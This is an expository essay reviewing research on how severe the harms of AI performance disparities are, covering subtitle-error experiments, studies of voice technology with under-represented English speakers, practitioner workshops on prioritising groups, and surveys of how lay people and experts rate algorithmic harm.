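Some of the harm from an error comes from how other people react. For example, viewers may think less of a speaker whose video has faulty automatic subtitles. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, measured this effect in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. They recruited 250 people in the United States online and analysed the responses of 207, after excluding those who failed attention checks, guessed the study's purpose or could not see one of the videos.

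The videos were one-minute extracts from talks by four South Asian male entrepreneurs. The researchers used a voice generator to make two versions of each, one with an Indian accent and one with an American accent, so that the speaker's appearance, gestures and words stayed the same. For the faulty subtitles, they ran the videos through seven transcription services and used the output of the least accurate, Google Meet, which had an average word error rate of 31%. Both accents had the same faulty subtitles. Each viewer watched two speakers with the same accent, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty ones, and rated both speakers on five-point scales.

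| Average rating | Faulty subtitles | Accurate subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.48 | 3.98 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.43 | 3.88 |
| Content, Indian accent | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Content, American accent | 3.80 | 4.26 |

Faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's rating by about half a point with either accent. Viewers gave lower scores on whether the speaker "articulated and pronounced clearly", one of the items in this rating, although the subtitles didn't affect the sound. They also thought the speaker was less knowledgeable. Ratings of the content also fell, by between a third and half a point.

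The statistical analysis found no difference between the accents in the size of this penalty. For the speaker's rating, the estimated difference was 0.00 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.24. The experiment therefore makes a very large difference unlikely, but it can't exclude one about half the size of the penalty. Kadoma and colleagues say they might have missed a real difference because each viewer heard only one accent, which makes comparisons less precise, and because the accents did not differ much. The American voice was laid over speech originally in an Indian accent, and a preliminary test found only a small difference between the two accents.

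Kadoma and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), subtitle errors did not affect viewers' opinions of the speaker or the content, but viewers judged equally accurate subtitles to be more helpful when the speaker had a non-standard accent. That experiment did not hold the speakers' appearance constant, so differences in looks or manner may have hidden an effect. The newer design is stronger in this respect, but the two results conflict, so the half-point penalty needs replication.

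### More errors or more harm per error?

The voice assistant and subtitle experiments point to different sources of disparity in harm. In the voice assistant experiment, the same errors harmed Black users more, whereas in the subtitle experiment, the same errors harmed speakers about equally, whatever their accent. Speakers with non-standard accents would still be worse off in practice, because recognisers make more errors with their speech.

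If the penalty grows in proportion to the word error rate, the estimated penalty of 0.45 points at a word error rate of 31% is about 0.015 points for each percentage point. Koenecke and colleagues found word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, so Black speakers would lose about 0.23 points more on a five-point scale, even if viewers penalised every error equally. This is a rough estimate, because the experiment compared only accurate subtitles with one set of faulty ones and so did not test whether the penalty is proportional.

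The two results are compatible because they concern different people's reactions. Wenzel and colleagues measured the feelings of speakers whose words the machine got wrong, and those feelings may depend on a lifetime of similar experiences. Kadoma and colleagues measured the opinions of viewers who had no stake in the error. Someone giving a talk with bad subtitles could feel worse about them than another speaker would, and the audience could also rate that person half a point lower.

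In the translation study, a typical correction took less time for the group with more errors. How much an error hurts each group depends on the kind of harm, so there is no general rule that it hurts a disadvantaged group more or that it hurts everyone equally.

Equal error rates would therefore remove some of these disparities but not others. If Google Translate made equally few errors in feminine and masculine forms, the extra editing would disappear. Equal error rates would also remove the subtitle disparity, if the penalty is the same for every accent. But if a voice assistant failed Black and white users equally often, at the experiment's higher rate, Black users would still lose more self-esteem. To reduce that difference, engineers would have to make errors rarer for everyone or change how the assistant responds after an error. Wenzel and colleagues suggest, for example, that an assistant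 could explicitly take the blame, but they did not test this.

### Repeated failure in daily life

A short experiment can't show what happens when small failures accumulate, so researchers have relied on diaries and surveys. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. The participants made short videos, answered questions when they used a device and re-enacted a bad experience.

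When errors occurred, 23 of the 30 participants felt frustrated, 15 felt angry and 10 felt anxious. Twenty-eight had changed the way they spoke so that the technology would understand them. Twenty said that changing their speech bothered them, 16 found it frustrating and five became self-conscious. One woman objected that she had to change "how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology".

These workarounds can make error rates understate harm. If a user switches to a more standard accent and the recogniser then works, the error rate falls, but the user is now doing extra work for every request. A test with recordings of natural speech would catch the original failure, whereas the product's logs would contain only successful requests in an altered voice.

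The percentages from the diary study can't serve as estimates for African Americans in general, because Mengesha and colleagues selected participants from 1,865 people who answered a screening survey and accepted only those who believed that errors occurred because of the way they spoke. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that some problems, such as a phone calling the wrong contact, may be just as common for other users. Participants also differed on whether race was the cause. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology did not understand people from their racial group, and nine disagreed.

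Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, carried out a larger survey between 2023 and 2025. They analysed responses from 215 speakers of under-represented varieties of English in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana. Of these speakers, 53.5% reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as a problem with the technology, 37% reported physical effort, and 27% felt self-conscious about their speech.

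The survey also asked how people coped, and the most common answer was repeating the request (83%). At the three sites that offered more detailed options, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 69% ended up doing the task by hand. About a quarter of all participants imitated the assistant's way of speaking, and 22% asked someone else to operate the device. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on "my white voice" for Siri, Apple's assistant, to get an immediate response.

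Some participants understood that the technology was at fault but still blamed themselves. A Navajo speaker in Tucson recalled always wondering "what am I doing wrong", but also said it was not the user's fault. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". In the diary study, when asked what caused the errors, only five people named their own way of speaking. That question may have missed some self-blame, because people can feel at fault without believing that they are.

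About half of the participants said they stopped using voice technology when it failed. Liang and Wassink treat this as complete abandonment, but everyone in the study also reported using the technology regularly. Some may have given up on a particular product, and others may have stopped only for the moment. The figure therefore does not show how many people lost the service permanently.

One question asked how much people would pay for a service that recognised their dialect better, which could serve as a measure of harm in money. In all, 63% said they would pay something, and 22% said they would pay at least $10 a month. Economists often use willingness to pay to value things that have no market price, but the answers also depend on income and on whether people think it fair to pay for something that other users already have. One Atlanta participant, who felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated"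 after the failures, expected compensation for helping to improve the system.

The sites rank differently on different measures:

| Site | Reported exclusion | Stopped using it | Would pay for a better service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson | 72% | 80% | 56% |
| Miami Beach | 63% | 56% | 54% |
| Gulf Coast | 53% | 36% | 82% |
| Atlanta | 44% | 48% | 59% |

The mostly Native American participants in Tucson were the worst off when judged by reported exclusion or by giving up, while the Gulf Coast participants were the worst off when judged by willingness to pay. Liang and Wassink also found the most self-blame among the Gulf Coast participants, although this group was the least likely to stop using the technology. Part of the variation may come from the samples, which were not random and included only 25 people in Tucson. Even so, the measures lack convergent validity, since they rank the groups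 differently. A team that used any one of them to measure severity would partly be choosing which community to prioritize.

### What direct measurement leaves out, and what it costs

None of these studies tracked people's health, income or legal position. Wenzel and colleagues cite research that links repeated microaggressions to depression and high blood pressure, but their experiment can't show whether a voice assistant's errors add to these risks. They had started a field study that used diaries and usage logs to look for longer-term effects.

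Kadoma and colleagues describe a plausible way that subtitle errors could reduce income. Some employers ask job applicants to record their answers to interview questions, and software adds subtitles before a manager watches the recording. Earlier research found more errors in these subtitles for applicants with non-standard accents, and the new experiment suggests that such errors lower viewers' ratings of a speaker. But the viewers in the experiment were not hiring anyone and saw only one minute of video. A manager who also has a CV to read may pay less attention to the subtitles than they did. Researchers would have to follow real applicants to find out how many miss out on jobs because of the errors.

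All three studies of voice technology recruited current users, so they also missed people who had already given up, a bias that also affects product logs. Liang and Wassink cite a survey in which about 76% of people who found the effort and worry of voice assistants excessive said they would never return to them. Other groups are absent for practical reasons. Savoldi and colleagues left out non-binary forms because unfamiliarity alone would have slowed some participants down. Wenzel and colleagues point to disabled Black users, who may depend on speech recognition in daily life and so could lose an essential tool as well as self-esteem.

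Direct measurement is also slow and expensive. Liang and Wassink needed two years and 494 recruits to get 215 usable responses. Mengesha and colleagues paid each of their 30 participants $150. Savoldi and colleagues had to choose between testing more participants and testing more translation systems, so they tested only one system, with 14 to 16 people for each sample. At 15 people per combination, a team studying 600 combinations of group and use would need about 9,000 participants, and would have to repeat the study whenever an update changed the errors.

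## What do AI teams do when they cannot measure severity?

A team with a launch date can't wait for a study with 9,000 participants, so it has to use the people and information it already has to decide which groups to worry about. To study how teams do this, Madaio and colleagues recruited 33 practitioners (people who build or manage AI products) from ten teams at three unnamed technology companies. Their products included text prediction, chatbots, meeting summaries, fraud detection and software that finds skills in résumés.

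### Too many groups for one test

The researchers first interviewed a manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. Team members then attended two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart, where a researcher led them through designing a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. Seven of the ten teams completed both phases.

Each team had to decide what good performance meant, which uses and places to consider, which people to focus on, what data to collect and how to judge the results. To choose the people, participants listed the direct stakeholders for whom the system seemed most likely to perform poorly. They then went through factors such as race, gender and age, and picked the groups most at risk. A team that chose age, for example, might compare people under 18, aged 18 to 65, and over 65.

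Every team listed far more stakeholders than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked participants which stakeholders and groups should come first. Participants discussed this question more than any other part of the workshops and agreed on little.

### Perceived severity as a proxy

Several participants wanted to start with the people poor performance would hurt most. One proposed a "severity level", and a teammate suggested "some measure of how bad it is for something to go wrong". But some teams recognised that they could not measure severity directly. A manager on a text-prediction team said they would have to use the "perceived severity of the harm" as a proxy.

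When a team cannot measure severity, its members meet, imagine what happens to someone when the product fails, and judge how bad that would be. The method is quick and needs no data about the affected group, so a team can use it before running any test. Its results depend on what the members know about the lives of people in that group.

Participants tried to make these impressions comparable. An applied scientist on the text-prediction team suggested multiplying the harm by the estimated share of users in the group. But a manager working on meeting summaries asked how to weigh a very severe problem for a few users against a milder one for many. The workshops produced no answer. Madaio and colleagues warn that such calculations can favour the majority, since a large group with a mild problem may outrank a small, more marginalised group with a serious one.

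The applied scientist also wanted to count "the accumulated harm" to a group from many small slights. A single bad text suggestion is a trivial harm, but someone who gets bad suggestions all day may feel that the product was made for other people. Two colleagues who agree on the facts could therefore rate the same failure very differently, because one is rating a single error and the other a year of them.

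A scientist on the chatbot team doubted that anyone could know the scale of an impact without measuring it. The scientist proposed comparing harms with benefits and giving priority to the group for which the team could make the biggest difference. This differs from ranking by severity because a team may be able to remove one group's mild problem completely but unable to fix another group's severe one.

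Madaio and colleagues object to putting harms and benefits on one scale, because AI systems affect many kinds of people in ways that are hard to measure. This is a fair warning about precise-looking scores, but it is less convincing as an objection to ranking, since a team that can test only three groups has to compare groups to choose which ones to test, with or without numbers.

The text-prediction team normally judged its features by how often users accepted a suggestion, but one manager pointed out that usage did not show whether a feature had achieved its purpose. The team had therefore invented new metrics for output quality, and wanted to measure how catastrophic its failures were. Such metrics could help separate bad errors from harmless ones, but they would still describe the text and not its effect on readers or writers.

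### Why the team had only its own judgement

The practitioners did not want to rely on their own impressions. Participants on the text-prediction team said they needed experts on harm to non-binary people and speakers of under-represented dialects, as well as people who had experienced such harm themselves. A manager on a text-summarisation team admitted not knowing what speakers of a particular dialect would want.

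However, the teams had no established way to reach these people. Their usual development process involved customers and users but not others whom the product affected, and many teams consulted users only for feedback on something they had already built. For example, the fraud-detection team's customers were companies that run money-transfer platforms, while the people at risk from its errors were those whose transfers the system might wrongly flag as fraud. When the team chose a performance metric, it brought together people who wanted the strictest possible detection and people on the business side who wanted fewer clients flagged, but nobody who represented the clients. One team member said that they "gave in to the commercial point of view". This may have helped some clients by reducing the number of flags, but the discussion was about overall performance, so it did not settle which groups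 would get the remaining false accusations.

When they had no outside help, participants suggested drawing on their team members' own experiences and identities. Madaio and colleagues consider this risky because many AI teams are demographically homogeneous. A text-prediction manager saw the same problem and feared that the team was looking for different harms from the ones customers experienced. A diverse team would know more, but the researchers doubt that recruitment alone would solve the problem, because companies can ignore or dismiss the few employees who speak for a marginalised group.

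Privacy rules often kept teams from collecting demographic information about users, so three teams discussed using data from their own team or company, for example by asking employees to volunteer it. One participant objected that the data would then come from "people who type like us, talk like us". If a team misjudges how badly its product serves speakers of a dialect, test data from the same office is likely to have the same bias, so it probably won't correct the mistake.

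Teams were also short of time, and every team reported pressure to expand into new countries and languages. The text-summarisation manager said that the team had to support all of them at once and ship faster, and that anything that slowed this down would cause tension. Another manager lacked expertise in most of the languages the product supported and had no resources on the kinds of harm language can do. The team's perception of severity in those languages was therefore little more than a guess.

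### Ease, publicity and customers

Participants also ranked groups by criteria unrelated to how much people suffer. Some teams favoured groups for which they already had data or contacts, and three of the seven considered how easily they could repair a disparity. Participants asked how a failure would affect the company's reputation, and one suggested imagining it as a newspaper headline. A developer on the chatbot team wanted to find offensive replies before users posted them on social media.

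The remaining criterion was the value of customers and markets. Participants on almost every team said their companies sorted markets into tiers and launched products in the most valuable ones first. A manager working on text prediction worried that if the product makes people more productive, speakers of a third-tier language who get it two years late will fall further behind. A disaggregated evaluation would not reveal this disadvantage, because it can only compare groups for which the product already exists.

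These criteria can also change how severe a harm seems. The text-prediction team's discussion of dialects shows how this could happen. One participant said the team could quickly and easily deal with problems for speakers of British English. Another asked whether poor service for these speakers would have a high, medium or low impact on the company's public image. This participant thought publicity was loosely tied to the harm people suffered, plus whatever makes a story go viral. They rated poor service for speakers of African American English higher on both measures, with "high" for severity and "medium or high" for publicity.

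The high severity rating is plausible, given the studies of voice technology described above. But the participant gave both ratings together and thought of publicity as partly a result of harm. People can easily reason in the opposite direction and treat a harm as severe because it would make news. Participants in several teams referred to scandals they had read about, such as Amazon's résumé-screening tool, and a harm that the press has covered is easier to imagine. Harm to speakers of a small dialect could get low ratings for both severity and publicity because no journalist has written about it. Madaio and colleagues did not test whether this happens, and a test would need separate ratings of harm and publicity for many groups.

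Ease can have a similar effect. The manager on the résumé team said that people who dictate their résumés were the highest priority because they might be at a disadvantage and the team was already working with an accessibility group. That may have been the right choice, since errors in a résumé can keep someone from getting a job. But the team's existing contacts had also brought this group to mind, and nobody can tell how high it would have ranked without them.

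A priority list may combine the criteria even when people think about them separately. Madaio and colleagues think AI systems are unlikely to perform especially badly for speakers of British English, and note that these systems do not typically marginalise them. If a team ranked these speakers near the top because the problem was cheap to fix, but recorded only "high priority", a colleague reading the list later might assume that the harm was severe. To prevent this, the team could record severity, cost of repair and publicity risk in separate columns.

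### Unfair rules, and the need to choose

Madaio and colleagues argue that all of these ways of ranking, including perceived severity, may compound existing inequities. A company tends to have data on the groups it already serves. Ranking by bad publicity favours people who use social media and can get others to listen, and the publicity usually comes after the damage. Valuable customers tend to belong to groups that already have more power. One manager criticised a company that calls itself "customer obsessed" for talking mainly to white men in corporate jobs because they make up most of its customers.

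A poor ranking can also be hard to correct. Several teams complained that their managers wanted evidence of a disparity before paying for the evaluation that would provide it. If a group ranks low, nobody tests how well the product works for it, so no evidence of a problem appears and the group is likely to rank low again.

This vicious circle is also the best argument for using perceived severity. Someone has to suspect a serious harm before there is proof of it, or no one will run the first test. A team that refuses to rank groups until it has better information is still making a choice, because it will probably test whichever groups its existing data happen to cover. The other criteria also have some merit. A quick fix for British English helps some users and does no harm unless it displaces more important work. Fear of publicity can make a company act when concern for users does not,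 as the improvements after the Gender Shades study suggest.

*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025) examines such constraints more closely, using interviews with 21 fairness experts from universities and industry about how business pressures shape evaluations. Smith and colleagues point out that earlier proposals for evaluating fairness often focused on ideal conditions and may have neglected the realities companies face. Michael Madaio, who led the earlier study, co-wrote the paper.

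In their 2022 paper, Madaio and colleagues do not ask teams to stop ranking either. They call for ways to involve affected people and experts before a product reaches a new region, and for something to counterbalance the pressure to launch. The practitioners instead wanted their companies to give them a list of groups that every product must serve well, which each team could then adapt. A list would save time and prevent teams from forgetting a group entirely. But Madaio and colleagues doubt that it would reflect the needs of marginalised people if the same business priorities shaped it. They also suspect that some participants wanted the company to relieve them of responsibility for the choice.

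A reasonable compromise for a team with little time would be to use its own severity ratings for a first ranking, then check as many as it can of the ratings it is least sure of. Talking to a few speakers of a dialect could reveal a consequence that nobody on the team had thought of. These conversations would not measure severity, and the researchers warn that token consultation can burden marginalised people without giving them any influence.

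### How common is the practice?

The study shows that teams may turn to perceived severity, but not how often they do. The paper attributes the idea to "some teams" without giving a number, and the phrase "perceived severity" comes from one participant. Much of the most detailed discussion comes from the same text-prediction team, including the multiplication by group size, the accumulated harm and both dialect examples.

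The participants were also probably more interested in fairness than most of their colleagues, because the researchers recruited partly through message boards on the subject. A manager whose team declined to join the workshops said that such work does little for someone trying to increase market share. Six of the seven teams that finished were developing language products, for which dialect is an obvious concern. Teams that make medical scanners or credit models might know more about the consequences of an error or have to follow rules about them.

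Most importantly, the workshops were planning exercises, and the researchers did not track which groups the teams later tested or which disparities they fixed. None of the teams discussed the questions between the first and second workshops, although the researchers had encouraged them to. People may also talk more about severity with a fairness researcher in the room than when they set a budget. Perceived severity could therefore influence teams' decisions less than the workshops suggest, and customers and deadlines could influence them more.

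### Has practice changed since 2021?

Companies do more fairness work now than when Madaio and colleagues wrote their paper in 2021 (published in 2022). *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative or after a public incident. Studies since 2023 more often describe established procedures, specialised jobs and regular use of fairness software. Some teams also keep databases of failures reported by users.

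These databases could improve severity judgements, because a complaint may describe what happened after an error. But they leave out anyone who did not notice the error or did not bother to report it, so they are not a representative sample of harms. More testing does not remove the need for judgement either, because tests count errors and do not measure the harm those errors do.

Teams' contact with affected people has changed less. Deng and colleagues found that companies now involve users more often in testing, but mostly late in development and indirectly, for example through user-experience researchers. Many companies still struggle to recruit people from marginalised communities, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Teams also still lack time, and some recent participants said they could check for bias only superficially. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention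 that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Typical users took part in development in 58% of cases. 32% of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public.

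Respondents who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to involve it. This result is weak evidence about the public, because 4% of 130 is only about five respondents, too few to reveal a modest difference. The low figures still matter because people who don't use a system can suffer some of its worst errors, such as false face-recognition matches that have led to wrongful arrests, and most teams would have to imagine those harms. When asked who decided which stakeholders to involve, 44% of respondents named the developers and 35% the top executives, while only 14% named someone responsible for ethics. The sample was not random, since 99 of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies.

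Other practitioners may not consider severity at all. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Their recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so they probably reached more people with no special interest in it. Sixteen left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines, and only four treated it as a core value. Twelve did little or no evaluation of fairness, 11 substituted ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and only three used metrics designed for fairness.

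One participant said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". By that standard, a system could pass even if it got every item from a small group wrong. A team that uses overall accuracy as its proxy for fairness doesn't see disparities between groups, so it never has to ask which is most severe. Ten participants reported that their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, often because teams dealt with the requirements in meetings. If a team judges severity in such a meeting, nobody can later check the judgement against what happened.

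These findings are bleaker than the review's, but the two are compatible. The review draws partly on studies of fairness specialists and of large companies with dedicated teams. Boufaied and colleagues spoke mostly to people in teams of four to 12, and several of them were researchers or in their first two years of work. Deng and colleagues also report that start-ups find it harder than large companies to get support for this work.

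*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers who build recommendation systems at seven large technology companies lacked time for fairness work. But its 11 interviews took place in 2022, so they are better evidence about the period just after the workshops than about today.

Published tests for harm have not solved this problem either. In interviews for *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), 12 practitioners described obstacles to using such tests on products built with large language models. Some obstacles came from the tests, and others from the workplace, the models or the difficulty of measuring representational harm. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), also based on 12 interviews, explains that the interviews were meant to identify obstacles, not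 to show how common they are.

Neither Kallina and colleagues nor Boufaied and colleagues repeated the ranking exercise, so there is no later figure for how many teams use perceived severity. Direct observation is rare in this field. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. But one practitioner interviewed by Kallina and colleagues described what can happen after someone recognises a severe harm. The practitioner had found significant risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. According to the practitioner, management cared only about the company's reputation and would "do a bit" when bad press would affect the company's numbers.

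## How much does the severity rating depend on who is asked?

When a team rates severity itself, the result may depend on who is on the team. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed about 2,200 Americans the same examples of bias to test how much such ratings vary between people.

### The same pictures, different ratings

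Each participant saw screenshots of four image searches in random order. One was a neutral search for trees or flowers. The other three came from pairs of searches that earlier writers had criticised. The first pair showed professors who were all men, or doctors who were all white men. The second showed weddings or romantic couples, all of them heterosexual. The third showed babies who were all white, or chief executives who were all white men. Participants rated each result on a seven-point scale from totally unharmful to totally harmful, and the table gives the share who chose one of the three points on the harmful side. (The analysis covers 2,179 people, although the paper's abstract says 2,197.)

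| Participants | Professors or doctors | Weddings or couples | Babies or executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other gender | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other orientation | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other race | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

The gap between women and men was 18 to 24 percentage points. A team that acted only on results most raters called harmful would have acted on the results for professors and doctors if it had asked women, but not if it had asked men.

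But every group in the table put the three cases in the same order, with the babies and executives first and the couples last. For a team that needed only a ranking, the choice of raters would have mattered little here, as long as the same people rated every case. The ranking can change when different people rate different harms. If men had rated the babies and executives (56.0%) and everyone else had rated the professors and doctors (69.1%), the order of those two cases would have been reversed.

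Because the scale is ordinal, Kingsley and colleagues analysed it with ordinal regression, which uses the order of the answers and doesn't assume equal steps between them. The method compares odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. It takes a cut-off on the scale, compares the odds that people in two groups will rate above it, and repeats this for every cut-off, on the assumption that the ratio stays the same throughout. In symbols,

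log odds(rating above k) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … − t_k

where each x is a fact about the participant (1 for a marginalised gender, say, and 0 otherwise) and t_k is the threshold for cut-off k. Raising e to the power of b gives the ratio of the odds. For the professors and doctors, b for marginalised gender was 0.653, so the odds of a higher rating were about 1.9 times as high.

The raw percentages give a larger odds ratio than the regression does. Odds are 2.24 for 69.1% and 0.82 for 45.2%, a ratio of 2.7. The regression figure is smaller, probably because it adjusts for the other characteristics the researchers measured, such as sexual orientation and experience of discrimination.

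Having a marginalised sexual orientation raised the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, with the largest increase for the weddings and couples. Gender made the most difference for the professors and doctors, where women were missing. This fits the idea that people are most alert to harm against their own group, but the gender estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect of gender really differs between cases.

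Race did not follow the pattern. Participants of marginalised races gave ratings similar to those of white participants in two cases and lower ratings for the weddings and couples, where their odds of giving a higher rating were about 0.8 times those of white participants. Kingsley and colleagues speculate that media coverage has made people of every race alert to bias. That could explain similar ratings but not lower ones. The race variable also groups all non-white participants together, which may hide differences between them.

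In the voice assistant experiment described earlier, Black users did react more strongly than white users to identical errors. But those participants had just been misunderstood themselves, while participants in the search study were looking at screenshots of someone else's search.

People who had experienced more everyday discrimination gave higher ratings in all three cases. So did people with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations, but familiarity with algorithms made no clear difference. Kingsley and colleagues also conclude that awareness of social bias raises ratings, but their table doesn't support this well. People who said they were not aware at all gave the lowest ratings, but in two of the three cases the highest came from those who were "not very aware" rather than "very aware", perhaps because the labels were mixed up.

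### Why some people saw no harm

The researchers also read a sample of participants' explanations, including 108 from people who had rated a result as not harmful. The most common reason, given by 47 people, was that the search had worked, since the pictures matched the query and a user who wanted different ones could change the words. Another 31 thought the results were diverse enough, often because they had looked only at race. One participant saw no harm in the wedding pictures because they included couples of different races, "although there are more straight couples". Ten said the pictures only reflected society as it is.

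Among 108 people who chose a neutral rating, 36 had noticed that some groups were missing but didn't know whether this hurt anyone. Fourteen were unsure how much diversity would be enough.

When people did see harm, they most often said that the results erased a group (46 of 108). Others said the results devalued the group (19) or could discourage its members, such as girls who want to become doctors, from pursuing their goals (18).

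These are mainly representational harms, although Kingsley and colleagues link the discouraged ambitions to allocative harm. The study's participants did not judge a speech recogniser that fails on a dialect or a medical model that misses more cases in one group, so applying the result to performance disparities is an inference. The gap between raters could well be wider for such disparities. A participant can see at a glance that every doctor in a picture is a man, but one who has never lived with a 35% word error rate has to imagine how it affects someone's day.

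### Values, fairness and self-interest

Three other experiments and surveys suggest why judgements differ, but none measured severity. One measured how important people think various values are, and two measured perceived fairness. How unfair a harm is can differ from how severe it is, since a ten-second delay may be very unfair and a severe loss may be nobody's fault.

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked whether AI practitioners want the same things from AI as the public does. After attention checks, their survey included 516 people in a sample that matched the US census, 607 online crowdworkers and 140 practitioners. Each person picked the five most important values from a list of 12. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners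 picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often.

When participants in this survey rated values one by one in specific situations, practitioners rated them as less important on average than the public did. But the survey does not support the conclusion that developers care less about fairness than the people they serve. A team of practitioners might rank a fairness problem higher than the public would, yet give it a lower score.

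About half of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with a quarter of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important, and they made up a smaller share of the practitioners than of the public. People who had experienced discrimination did not differ much from others, unlike in the image-search study. They were more likely to put fairness before privacy, but no more likely to put it before performance. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics.

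Participants' priorities also depended on the system's purpose. They tended to put performance before fairness in a tool that diagnoses disease, and fairness before performance in one that decides on loans. If severity ratings also depend on purpose, the same group of raters may rate harm as more severe in one product than in another.

People's own stake in a decision can outweigh their concern for other groups, as Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They told 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, that a new algorithm would decide who qualified for better-paid work. Half saw a table of very unequal error rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The other half saw rates of about 6.4% for every group. Each worker then learned whether they had passed, which the researchers had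 decided at random.

On a seven-point scale, failing lowered a worker's rating of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points, while unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. This study is the closest in this section to a study of performance disparity, because participants looked at error rates for each group. It suggests that users for whom a product works well will be lenient about its failures with other people. It also suggests the opposite bias, because workers who failed gave lower ratings whether or not the algorithm treated groups equally.

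Details unrelated to the harm also affected the ratings. With the rest of the description held at its baseline, unequal error rates lowered ratings by about 1.1 points if an outside company had built the algorithm, but by only 0.1 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. People were presumably judging blame as well as outcomes. People rating severity may also let blame affect their ratings, and developers rating their own product have an obvious reason to do so.

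What people read beforehand can even reverse the difference between groups of raters. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), 716 Americans read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. About half first read two paragraphs on the history of racial discrimination in hiring. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness from −3 to 3. The averages below are for the fairness of its outcomes and are derived from the published regression.

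| Participants | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| All others | −1.56 | −1.17 |

All four groups thought the algorithm was unfair. The history made white participants harsher and other participants more lenient, so the overall average hardly changed. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of how biased human managers have been may make even a discriminatory algorithm look better by comparison. That is a guess, and "all others" combines Black, Asian and mixed-race participants, who have different histories. A team that briefs its raters to fill gaps in their knowledge cannot assume that this will bring their ratings closer together, and it should at least give every rater the same briefing.

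### What experts call severe

Asking experts is a common way to get around the limits of lay judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The list of 24 risks included "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "unequal performance across groups", which is another term for performance disparity. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. At the start, 100 said they had expertise in discrimination and misrepresentation, and 89 in unequal performance.

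Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The researchers defined the levels for ten areas of harm, and shortened definitions for three of those areas appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias |
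| 2. Minor | Up to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

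One expert's comment on discrimination shows how the scoring works. If organisations carried on as usual, this expert put 70% on "substantial" and 30% on "severe", which gives an average level of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. The average treats the levels as evenly spaced, although the table shows they aren't. It also hides how unsure an expert is. Someone certain of level 3 and someone who splits the points equally between levels 1 and 5 both score 3.0.

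Three risks, including dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, had the highest average score, 3.49. Neither discrimination nor unequal performance was in the top five, which all scored at least 3.44. The panel on average still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

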